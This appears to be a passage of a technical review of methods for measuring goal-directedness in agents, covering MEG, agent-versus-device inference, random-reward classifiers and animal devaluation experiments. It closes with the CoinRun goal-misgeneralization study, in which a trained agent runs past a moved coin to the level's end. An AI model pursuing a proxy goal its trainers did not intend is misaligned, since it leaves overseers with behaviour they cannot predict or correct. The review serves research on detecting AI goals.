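These recipes assign utilities to actions *in particular situations*. Utilities for actions alone aren't always enough. In the corridor, each action corresponds to one final position, and the cheese-seeker scores 0 with respect to final position. But if goals can depend on everything a system observes and does, every deterministic policy fits some goal perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful, since that text consists of its actions.

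### Keeping trivial goals out

MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial goals by leaving the system's actions out of the targets, for example by defining utilities over the states of a Markov decision process. A counting argument from Cao and colleagues helps explain why this works. In a grid with forty squares and four moves, a policy that stays the same over time has 120 independent probabilities, three for each square. A reward function over squares and moves has 160 numbers, enough to match them all, but a utility function over squares alone has only 40, so it can't match most policies exactly.

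Leaving out actions helps less when the states reveal them, as the final position does in the corridor. The score also depends on whether a goal may refer to the whole path. Suppose a mouse starts in square 3 of a five-square corridor and takes three steps: right, left, and left again. If each square has a fixed utility, the mouse scores 0.69 out of a possible 2.08 nats. It visits squares 4, 3 and 2 once each, which is also the average for a mouse that only likes square 3 and steps to either side of it at random. If a goal can be any function of the path, one candidate assigns 1 to this exact path and 0 to all others, and the mouse scores 2.08.

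Fixed utilities for states therefore exclude many trivial goals, but they also exclude some real ones. For example, no fixed values for the squares of a corridor can capture the goal of a guard who has to visit both ends in turn, because staying at the more valuable end would be at least as good. More generally, Abel and Ho review a proof that, in finite decision processes, some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the most recent state.

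MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex goals as an alternative in a footnote. Orseau, McGill and Legg also give simpler goals more weight when they compare agents with devices. A forum post, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, proposes a strict version that excludes any goal whose shortest program is longer than the system's shortest program. This rules out defining a goal by simulating the system. The post also subtracts a term for how easily random behavior would reach the goal. The length rule does little for simple systems, since "always walk right" and "be at the right-hand end" are about equally short. There is also no general method for computing the length of the shortest program.

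A fixed penalty also matters less as observations accumulate. Suppose the penalty is ten bits (6.9 nats) larger for the goal that distinguishes cheese on the right from cheese on the left. For the fourth mouse in the table, this goal predicts each trial about 0.03 nats better than plain cheese-seeking, so it overtakes the simpler goal after a little over 200 trials. The penalty can screen out goals that fit noise, but not goals that merely restate a real regularity in the behavior.

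Armstrong and Mindermann raise a deeper objection to relying on simplicity. In their setup, an observer must infer both a person's reward function and their *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions, biases included. Any such pair determines the person's policy. Given that policy, a few more lines of code produce the trivial reward function and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This trivial pair is therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of the behavior, at least in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives another explanation of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it.

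This objection applies only partly to MEG, which fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the system is soft-optimal at some value of β. With that planner, "win at Go" is a much shorter description than a list of moves. The reversed explanation is still possible because β can be negative. Fixing the planner also means that a system's score for a goal will be too low if the system pursues that goal with systematic biases that no soft-optimal policy shares.

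The measurer can also fix a small class of goals before looking at the behavior. This avoids the problem Dennett saw in the lectern, because nobody can tailor the goal to fit what the system did. It also makes a high score more informative, because fewer policies reach it. In the corridor, two of the four deterministic policies reach 0.69 when the cheese is the only target, but all four do when both targets are considered. To check whether a class is too large, the measurer can build a policy by picking one action at random for each situation and see whether it scores as high as the system of interest.

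The danger of a small class is that it may not include the system's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score does not show that a system has no goal. This seems the right way to read it, and it means that a report of a score should always name the targets. (It should also say how finely the measurer divided them into outcomes, which can change the score as well.)

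### Searching with a neural network

Even a restricted class may contain infinitely many utility functions. To search such a class, MacDermott and colleagues' Algorithm 2 uses a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs its utility. The network's weights play the role of θ. The search runs as it does for β alone, but each step also changes the weights in proportion to

E_π[∇_θ *U*] − E_model[∇_θ *U*],

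the gap between the observed policy and the model policy in the average gradient of the utility. (As printed, the algorithm adds this change to β instead of to θ, evidently by mistake.)

This update is easier to understand if θ is a list with one number for each square. The gradient for a square is then the number of visits to it. The update raises the utility of squares that the observed system visits more often than the model does and lowers the utility of squares it visits less often. The search ends when the two visit each square equally often. Predictive accuracy has a single peak in this case, as it does when only β varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

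With a neural network, the search can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. The weights there still define a utility function in the class, whose score can't exceed the class maximum, so the algorithm gives a lower bound. The network may also be unable to represent every utility function over the targets, so the true score could be higher for that reason too. In problems so large that the measurer has to estimate soft values and expected utilities from samples, the lower bound is only approximate.

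Fitting goals to a limited record of behavior biases the score upward, as fitting β does. As a rule of thumb, each number the measurer fits to *n* trials of goalless behavior inflates the score by about 1/(2*n*) nats. For a coin-tossing mouse observed for 50 trials, the average overestimate is about 0.01 nats with the cheese as the only target and 0.02 with both targets. A neural network can fit many more accidental patterns, so using separate data for fitting and scoring matters more when the class of goals is large.

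### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square up. The reward is +10 for each step in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For unknown-utility MEG, the researchers used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and averaged the results of several runs with random starting weights.

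In one experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the back column. For each region, they scored a policy that was optimal for the corresponding reward function.

| Squares in the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
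| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

With one goal square, unknown-utility MEG is lower than known-utility MEG. The search must have missed the true maximum, because the class of all utility functions over squares includes the actual reward function. The true score for that class is therefore at least 37.8, so the search fell short by at least 3.5 nats on average. Averaging the runs makes the shortfall larger than necessary, since every run gives a valid lower bound and the highest one is the most informative. Including the known reward function as an extra candidate would have raised the score to at least 37.8. With only forty squares, a plain list of utilities would have avoided the problem of multiple peaks.

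Known-utility MEG falls by more than half as the goal region grows from one square to three. MacDermott and colleagues' explanation is that success at an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying, as with the mouse with four doors. An optimal policy scores below the maximum only when some moves tie for best. A larger goal region can create ties because the agent gets +10 per step in any of its squares, so an agent inside it may have several equally good moves.

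The score then rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four, although the paper's text describes only a decrease. This may be because an extra goal square can also break ties. Suppose a mouse in square 3 of the five-square corridor has two steps and gets 1 for each step that ends in a goal square. If the goal squares are 1 and 5, going left twice and going right twice are equally good, so an optimal mouse scores 0.69. If square 4 is also a goal, only going right twice earns 2, and the optimal mouse's score rises to 1.39. Something similar might happen in CliffWorld. Part of the rise could also come from the search for β, which has to stop at a finite value. Random starting weights can't be the reason, because known-utility MEG doesn't use them.

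Unknown-utility MEG stays high for all four regions. MacDermott and colleagues plotted where the optimal policy spends its time and found that, even with four goal squares, the policy consistently heads for the nearest part of the region. A utility function that gives high values only to those nearer squares predicts the policy better than the actual reward function does, because fewer other policies do well under that utility function.

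The best-scoring goal is therefore narrower than the one for which the researchers computed the policy. The same happens with the four-door mouse if two doors have cheese behind them and the mouse always goes through the same one. It scores 0.69 for getting cheese and 1.39 for going through that door. So a high unknown-utility score is good evidence that the behavior closely fits some goal, but poor evidence that the best-fitting goal produced it. If someone walled off the nearest goal squares, the narrow goal and the actual one would lead to different moves.

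In their other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied how often the policy made mistakes. An *ε-greedy* policy takes a random action with probability ε and the optimal action otherwise.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
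| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall toward zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should, but at ε = 0.1 the unknown-utility score is more than ten times the known-utility score. The unknown-utility score is 26.1, about a quarter below the optimal policy's 34.3, which is roughly what one would expect. If the agent has four moves, it makes the optimal one with probability 0.925, and the remaining randomness limits its score to 1.04 of a possible 1.39 nats per step, also a loss of about a quarter.

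The known-utility score, by contrast, is 2.4, which is 94 percent below the optimal policy's 37.8, and MacDermott and colleagues don't explain why. Known-utility MEG depends only on expected reward, so this score implies that a policy only 2.4 nats less random than chance over the whole run could earn as much as one that makes the optimal move more than nine times in ten. That could be true if the agent loses most of its reward through a few slips onto the cliff, but the paper doesn't report the expected rewards needed to check. Until someone checks, the score is weak evidence about how sensitive MEG is to small errors.

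### Means and ends

The four-door mouse scores higher for the door than for the cheese, even though it presumably goes through the door to get the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if an intermediate variable *S* screens off a later variable *T* from the system's decisions, the system's MEG for *S* is at least as high as its MEG for *T*. Screening off means that once we know *S*, also knowing the decisions doesn't help us predict *T*. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals *pseudo-terminal* because the system appears to want them for their own sake.

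The proof translates every goal about *T* into a goal about *S*. Suppose a mouse wants to be full, with utility 1 for being full and 0 for being hungry. Eating the cheese makes it full with probability 0.9, and it is full with probability 0.2 if it misses the cheese. Now assign 0.9 to getting the cheese and 0.2 to missing it. In general, the new utility of each value of *S* is the average utility of *T* given that value:

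U_S(*s*) = Σ_t P(*T* = *t* | *S* = *s*) × U_T(*t*).

Because *S* screens off *T*, these probabilities are the same for every policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under both goals, and both goals have the same most random policy at each level of competence. Goals about cheese thus yield every prediction that goals about fullness do. The class for *S* may also contain other goals, which can raise the score but not lower it.

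So where the screening condition holds, the highest score can't show that a system values the end rather than the means. The condition fails in the original corridor. There, the mouse's final position does not screen off the cheese from the mouse's movement, because the cheese's location affects both where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. The cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for its own position. Moving the cheese changes which position is useful, so the measurer can distinguish the end from the means.

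When the environment stays the same, different goals can explain the same behavior. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy that gives every action some probability, one can choose the long-term value of each state arbitrarily and still find a reward function that produces exactly that policy. For example, the soft-optimal mouse with two steps to reach cheese in square 5 goes right with probability ⅔ from square 3 and ¾ from square 4. This behavior fits a mouse that plans to reach the cheese, but it fits equally well a mouse that ignores the future and enjoys each step for its own sake, with utilities of log ⅔ for stepping right from square 3, log ⅓ for stepping left, and so on. Both goals give the same score, 0.14 nats. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

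Cao and colleagues also prove that observing an agent under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can identify its reward function up to a constant, if the agent is soft-optimal for the same reward function in both. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention behind an action by the agent's reasons for choosing it.

MacDermott and colleagues also see a practical benefit in their theorem. An agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow, so a measurer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal. But this is guaranteed only if "tomorrow" includes everything through which the agent's decisions could affect next week, such as a message the agent has scheduled for Friday. Including everything may make the class of goals so large that almost any policy scores well. In principle,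 a score of zero for tomorrow's complete state would rule out goal-directedness toward anything it screens off, at least in that environment. Algorithm 2 can't establish a score of zero for a neural network, because it gives only a lower bound, and a low result may just mean that the search failed.

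## What rival explanations do other measures test a goal against?

MEG compares a goal with uniform chance, which is easy to beat. Suppose a clockwork mouse turns right at every wall, and cheese often lies along its route. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese predicts its moves better than chance does, so the mouse gets a positive score, even though the rule "turn right at walls" predicts its moves better still. Orseau and colleagues' measure instead compares goals with mechanical rules, while Xu and Rivera's compares different processes that could have produced the policy.

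### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a system either as a *device*, by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, by stating what it optimizes. Any system can be described both ways, so they ask which kind of description makes the observed actions more probable.

The measurer doesn't have to pick a single rule or a single goal in advance. Each possible device *d* gets a prior weight *w*_d, and the device mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to the observed actions *y*, given the inputs *x*:

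M_d(*y* | *x*) = Σ_d *w*_d × *d*(*y* | *x*).

The agent mixture does the same for goals. Each utility function *u* gets a weight *w*_u, and π_u is the behavior to expect from an imperfect pursuer of *u*:

M_g(*y* | *x*) = Σ_u *w*_u × π_u(*y* | *x*).

The two mixtures start with equal probability, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent | *y*, *x*) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Averaging penalizes long lists of candidate goals. With four equally weighted goals, even a goal that predicts every move perfectly contributes only a quarter of its probability to the mixture, a loss of log 4 = 1.39 nats. With forty goals, the loss is 3.69 nats. Adding candidate goals can never lower a MEG score, but with averaging, adding goals that don't fit the behavior makes the agent description less probable.

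The model of imperfect pursuit is ε-greedy, except that the random action taken with probability ε is never one of the best. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the paper averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent makes twenty moves and each is the only best one. The average then gives the whole sequence a probability of 1/21, which is a negative log-likelihood of 3.04 nats. Uniform guessing among four moves would give 27.73. (The negative log-likelihood is the total of the −log *p* penalties over all the moves, so lower is better.)

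In this model, all mistakes are equally likely, whether stepping off a cliff or taking a slightly longer path. A soft-optimal policy makes worse mistakes less often. The range of ε also includes agents that avoid their goals. When one move in four is best, an agent with ε = ¾ chooses uniformly at random, and at higher values it takes the best move less often than chance. Like unsigned MEG, the agent mixture therefore gives some credit for consistent failure.

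### Seven scores in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid that contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The only goals they allowed were reaching one of these balloons.

In the paper, a device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead, which may be a wall, empty floor or one of the balloons. This gives 24 contexts and 4^24 (nearly 300 trillion) deterministic rules. The paper allows each context its own probabilities for the four moves and treats every set of probabilities as equally likely beforehand. The device mixture's predictions then adapt to the system's past behavior. The first time a context arises, each move has probability ¼. If the system always responds to that context in the same way, the probability of that response rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then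 4/7.

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory under the two mixtures. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between these two values.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for device |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
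| follows walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |
| changes goals, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| changes goals, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |

For the direct route, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. The agent mixture therefore makes the trajectory exp(6.85) ≈ 940 times as probable as the device mixture does, and the posterior probability of an agent is 940/941, or 99.9 percent. (For the wall-follower, the paper prints 17.24 as the negative log of the agent's posterior probability, where the two likelihoods give 25.46. The verdict is the same either way.)

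A device explains circling well because the same few contexts recur. If the triangle circles a two-by-two square of open floor for 25 steps, four contexts arise six or seven times each, and the learning rule gives 18.08 nats, close to the 18.01 in the table. The four balloon goals explain circling even worse than uniform guessing, which would give 25 × 1.39 = 34.66 nats.

The odds in favor of an agent are much higher for the slow route than for the direct one, even though the triangle wastes thirty steps on the way, because a longer trajectory provides more evidence. On the slow route, the agent mixture improves on chance by only about 0.29 nats per step, out of a possible 1.39. The posterior therefore measures how confident we should be that some goal explains the behavior better than a device does, not how single-mindedly the system pursues that goal.

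Neither a device nor an agent describes the random trajectory well. Over 100 steps, uniform guessing gives 138.63 nats, better than either mixture. Both mixtures include uniform chance, as a device with equal probabilities or an agent with a high ε, but they do slightly worse because they spread their weight over many alternatives. The method has to divide all the probability between devices and agents, so it assigns a 92 percent probability to the random walker being a device. If chance were a third candidate with the same prior weight, its posterior would be about 95 percent and the device's about 5 percent.

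The verdict on the wall-follower also depends on the four goals considered. Avoiding walls wasn't one of them, though Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to attribute that goal to the system. The trajectory is strong evidence against a balloon-seeker, but the analysis doesn't test for any other kind of agent.

### Allowing changes of mind

People often change goals partway through a task, so Orseau and colleagues added a *switching prior*. At step *t* the agent keeps its current goal with probability *t*/(*t* + 1) and otherwise switches to another, so switches become rarer over time. They used it for one trajectory, in which the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then turns toward another. As the table shows, the switching prior reverses the conclusion about this trajectory, because without it most of the trajectory looks like a very poor attempt to reach either balloon.

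The added flexibility carries a penalty, which is about log 21 + log 4 = 4.43 nats for a switch at step 20. Each correctly predicted move gains up to 1.39 nats over chance, so the gains can offset the penalty within four moves. This seems reasonable for a person who remembers an errand. But a mechanical system that drifts toward one balloon for a while and then toward another can also pass for an agent that changes its mind, if the devices on the list are bad at predicting drift.

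### Which devices count?

The allowed devices matter as much as the allowed goals. In the idealized version of the method, the devices are all possible computer programs, and a program of *n* bits has weight 2^−*n*. This weighting is a form of the Solomonoff prior, which favors short programs and ignores how long they take to run. One of these programs is an interpreter that reads the description of a goal and works out the best actions. Every agent is therefore also a device, whose program is longer than the goal's description only by the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, the odds in favor of an agent can never exceed 2^*c* to 1, however long one watches. For a ten-bit interpreter, the limit is 1,024 to 1.

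Orseau and colleagues suggest a *speed prior* instead, which also penalizes programs for the time they take. Planning is slow, so a device that works by planning receives a large penalty. But the agent mixture receives no penalty for its planning time, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent. As an example of a remedy, they propose squaring the weight of each goal, which lowers the weight of a ten-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. The theory doesn't establish squaring as the right correction, and a different one could reverse a close verdict.

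### Random rules and random goals

Xu and Rivera don't ask which goal a policy pursues. They ask how likely someone would be to get this policy by choosing a goal at random and optimizing for it, compared with writing down the policy itself at random. They describe three ways to generate a policy in a Markov decision process:

1. Uniform policy sampling picks a random action for every state.
2. Uniform reward sampling gives every state or transition a random reward, usually between −1 and 1, and then finds a near-optimal policy for those rewards.
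3. Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but gives rewards only to some randomly chosen states or transitions, with rewards at or near zero everywhere else.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio, such as

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies).

For example, a mouse that lives in two rooms and at each step either stays or changes rooms has four deterministic policies, each with probability ¼ under random policy sampling. If each room gets a random reward, the best policy is always to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. "Settle in the left room" and "settle in the right room" therefore each have probability ½ under random rewards, and a ratio of 2 (½ divided by ¼). "Never move" and "always change rooms" have a ratio of 0, because no pair of unequal rewards makes either optimal.

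The rival here is a randomly chosen policy, which is a fixed rule with arbitrary entries. Unlike the coin-tossing mouse, it does the same thing every time it returns to a state, so it is a kind of device. Xu and Rivera describe it as a rough approximation to the device mixture, which they consider more elegant.

In larger environments, nobody can list every reward function, so the researchers estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate half of the policies by one method and half by the other, then train the classifier to tell which method produced each policy. If the classifier assigns probability *p* to a policy having come from the random-reward method, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*) by Bayes' rule, so a *p* of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4.

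This ratio is higher for policies that are optimal for many goals, whereas MEG searches for the one goal that fits best. A mouse that pursues a single unusual goal with perfect skill could have a low ratio, because few random rewards would lead to the same policy. Xu and Rivera argue that a policy suited to many reward functions is likely to generalize across tasks and to choose actions for their consequences. That may be true, but the ratio then measures how typical a policy is among optimizers, and an atypical policy can still optimize for a goal.

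Sparse rewards are meant to exclude convoluted goals, since rewards for a few states are simpler to specify than rewards for every state. A forum post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, likewise argues that a test of coherence has to restrict what the utility is about. A policy that is optimal for a few distant rewards must also look ahead, so the researchers also use a third ratio, the probability of a policy under sparse rewards divided by its probability under dense ones. In this ratio, the rival explanation is also a kind of optimization, and a high value means that the policy looks like the pursuit of a few important states.

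### Ten states and a taxi

In the simplest experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic decision processes with ten states and four actions. In each state, one action left the state unchanged. They solved half of the processes for sparse random rewards, gave the other half random policies, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy chose to stay put, followed by the number of other states within reach along its path, and then how long it took to settle into a loop. Combining the features improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies with a high rating stayed put less and passed through states with more exits, which agrees with earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to keep their options open.

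The same clues failed to separate sparse from dense rewards. The method also worked less well when the researchers made the transitions random. They drew 10,000 reward functions for such a process, saw no optimal policy more than three times, and took this as a sign that the optimal policies were almost equally likely. But with ten states and four actions there are about a million policies. Even a policy ten times as likely as the average would probably not come up in 10,000 draws, so the test could easily have missed large differences.

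The second experiment used Taxi, a standard training environment in which a simulated taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. It has 500 states and six actions, too many for the exact method as the researchers applied it. Instead of sampling near-optimal policies, they trained fifty policies on sparse rewards, which fell in 1 percent of the states, and fifty on dense ones. A classifier could tell them apart well. The researchers then tried it on policies that it had not been trained on:

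- Policies trained on the ordinary Taxi reward looked strongly like dense-reward policies, however long the training lasted. That reward is itself somewhat sparse, with 20 points for a delivery and small penalties otherwise.
- Policies that used a search algorithm to look ahead got about the same rating, with less confidence. The researchers had expected them to look more goal-directed.
- When the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the rating hardly changed.

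The last result is the most damaging, because a taxi that drives in circles instead of delivering its passenger should score lower on any measure of goal-directedness. In another test, the researchers took the actions that kept the taxi in place and changed about half of them to moves. The altered policies looked even more like dense-reward policies than the originals did. A classifier that mostly counts how often a policy stays in place would behave this way.

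An earlier forum post on the same approach, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, reported better results, with ratings that matched the researchers' intuitions for all three kinds of test policy, including the damaged ones. But ratings of ordinary Taxi policies began to fall after about 10,000 episodes of training, and the post raised the concern that the classifier was detecting quirks of the training process. Xu and Rivera reasonably call their own Taxi results inconclusive. They also included in the test group only classifiers that had done better than guessing on held-out policies, so the held-out results make the group look somewhat better than it is.

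### Is sparse training a stand-in for having a goal?

For the language model LLaMA-2-7B, Xu and Rivera replaced sparse and dense rewards with sparse and dense training losses. The dense loss measures how well the model predicts every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, while the sparse loss uses only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They fine-tuned copies of the model with each loss on grade-school math problems, then trained a classifier on the copies' internal activations, so this test no longer measures behavior.

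The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. It rated models trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token. The researchers report more than 70 percent accuracy for the dense loss. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The one-token classifier labeled a model trained this way as sparse with about 66 percent accuracy, a result the researchers call tentative.

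So the classifier does detect something about how the models were trained. It is much less clear that this has anything to do with goals, because the two losses have the same target. Suppose a text has four tokens, with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The dense loss is their average, 3. The sparse loss is the loss on one token picked at random, which also averages 3. Apart from how they weight long and short texts, both losses push the model in the same direction on average, but the sparse loss is noisier and uses less of each text. A classifier could distinguish the models by the noise or by how much they had learned.

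The model's predictions don't affect the rest of the text during this training, either. In a decision process with sparse rewards, a policy has to choose early actions that lead to a reward much later. A language model trained to predict one token of a fixed text has no path to choose. (The published code may have another problem. It selects random tokens from the predictions and from the correct answers in two separate steps. Unless both steps select the same positions, the sparse loss compares predictions with unrelated tokens. The paper doesn't show the function that selects them, so someone would have to check.)

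Even in a decision process, reward sparsity is a doubtful sign of a goal. Potential shaping can turn a single reward for reaching the cheese into a reward at every step, positive for moving closer and negative for moving away, without changing which policies are optimal. Two mice, each trained on one of these rewards, could learn the same policy, and it would be odd to call one more goal-directed than the other.

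Rajcic and Søgaard cite the equation of sparsity with goal-directedness as an example of how hard it is, on such accounts, to specify where goal-directedness begins. Xu and Rivera acknowledge part of this difficulty. They have no ground truth to check the classifier against, and they say that assuming a certain kind of training produces goal-directed policies would mean assuming the hypothesis under test. Their experiments so far show that one can recognize a training method from its effects. That would matter for measuring goals only if someone first showed that the training method produces goals.

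### Length of description as a rival

Other definitions compare a goal with a direct description of the behavior. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy at some goal, then subtracts the length of the shortest description of that goal and the agent's prior beliefs. The score is the largest difference that any choice of goal and beliefs gives. One can read it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A contrived goal that rewards whatever the policy does has a description about as long as the policy's, so it scores about zero. A wall-follower can't score high either, because its program is short.

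*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) uses Bayes' theorem to infer the goals of patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. A goal is more probable the better the pattern serves it, but less probable if the goal is complicated or if many other patterns would serve it equally well. This last condition resembles MEG's discount for easy goals.

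In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has certain beliefs and a certain goal. They don't compare this interpretation with a rival explanation, so a system can pass the test even when a much simpler mechanical description predicts it just as well.

### A clockwork mouse and its cheese

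The following example shows how much a measure's result can depend on the choice of rival explanation. A clockwork mouse walks around the eight open squares of a three-by-three room with a block in the middle. It goes straight ahead and turns right whenever it meets a wall, so it always moves clockwise. Whenever it reaches a piece of cheese, another appears one to seven squares farther along. Over 28 pieces, each distance comes up four times, so the mouse takes 112 steps in all.

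The mouse ignores the cheese, but it reaches a piece every 4 steps on average, whereas a mouse that chose among the four directions at random would need 24. Clockwise is the best move when the cheese is up to three squares ahead. At four squares both ways are equally good, and beyond that the mouse should turn back. Clockwise is therefore among the best moves in 88 of the 112 steps.

The table compares five explanations of the mouse's moves. All except chance and the first device use a single unknown error rate, averaged as in the ε-greedy model. The devices sense only their last move and whether there is a wall ahead. The last column is for a modified environment in which the cheese always appears one, two or three squares ahead.

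| Explanation | Cheese anywhere on the ring | Cheese always close ahead |
|---|---|---|
| uniform chance | 155.27 | 155.27 |
| agent that wants the cheese | 97.99 | 4.73 |
| device with unknown probabilities in each context | 52.18 | 52.18 |
| device with an unknown fixed rule | 15.82 | 15.82 |
| device that turns right at walls | 4.73 | 4.73 |

With cheese anywhere on the ring, the goal explains the mouse's behavior better than chance does, by 57 nats, or 0.51 per step. If chance were the only rival, this would be strong evidence that the mouse wants cheese. MEG would also be positive, because the mouse gets far more cheese than a random one. But every device in the table explains the behavior better than the goal does. Even for the weakest device, the kind that Orseau and colleagues used, the odds favor the device over the goal by more than 10^19 to 1.

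When the cheese is always close ahead, the result depends on which devices are allowed as rivals. The cheese-seeker now predicts every move. The odds favor it by more than 10^20 to 1 over the learning device and by about 65,000 to 1 over the device with an unknown fixed rule, but they are exactly even between it and the device that turns right at walls. A measurer who already had the right-turn rule in mind would find no evidence for a goal, while one who had to discover the rule from the behavior would be almost certain that the mouse was an agent.

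Placing a piece of cheese five squares ahead would distinguish the two explanations, because the shortest way to it is three squares back. More laps around the same ring would not help, since both explanations predict every step.

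## What does changing the environment reveal about a goal?

An experimenter can distinguish the clockwork mouse from one that seeks cheese by moving the cheese, and other experiments on goals use the same logic. The experimenter finds two explanations that fit the behavior so far, makes a change for which they predict different behavior, and observes what the system does. Everything else has to stay the same, or a third explanation may account for the result. Psychologists designed experiments of this kind for rats long before anyone tried them on neural networks.

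### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know that pressing produces it. Or it may press out of habit, because training has made the lever trigger a press regardless of the result. These explanations predict different behavior if the food loses its appeal while the rat is away from the lever.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of pressing. They then made one of the foods repellent by pairing it with illness. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When the rats returned to the lever, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. This happened in both experiments, one that gave the two foods on separate days and one that alternated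 them within each session.

The control group had also been ill, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn from the test itself that pressing led to food they now disliked. They had to combine their earlier learning that the lever gave this food with their new aversion to it. Later tests, in which the rats could work for food again, confirmed that the aversion was about equally strong in both groups.

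Experimenters can also reduce a food's value by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes before the test to drink either the flavor of liquid food they had earned by pressing or a different flavor. Each mouse was tested once after each flavor, and the mice drank similar amounts both times, so they weren't fuller for one test than the other. Mice with only brief training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had earned than after drinking the other one. With long practice, animals may keep pressing for a food they no longer want, so the same action can be goal-directed early in training and a habit later.

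A companion test, contingency degradation, keeps the food the same but breaks the link between pressing and getting food. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, mice first learned to press for pellets that became available about once a minute on average. For the next seven days, some mice continued as before, while others received pellets at random times on a similar schedule, whether they pressed or not. Pressing gained this second group nothing, so a mouse that had pressed to get pellets had a reason to stop. The next day, the researchers tested the mice for 15 minutes without pellets.

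*Actions and Habits (2018)* explains why psychologists want both kinds of evidence. A goal-directed action requires a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. Devaluation tests the desire. Because the belief is also required, any effect of devaluation must depend on the link between action and outcome. In the terms used here, devaluation changes the utility function, and contingency degradation changes the environment.

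The two tests don't always agree. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites studies in which damage to hippocampal structures left rats sensitive to devaluation but insensitive to the broken link between action and outcome. Such a rat looks goal-directed on one test and habitual on the other, so a report that an animal "passed" means little unless it also says what the experimenter changed.

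### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind on artificial agents uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward in training, as with the mouse whose cheese is always on the right.

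The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the goal its trainers intended.

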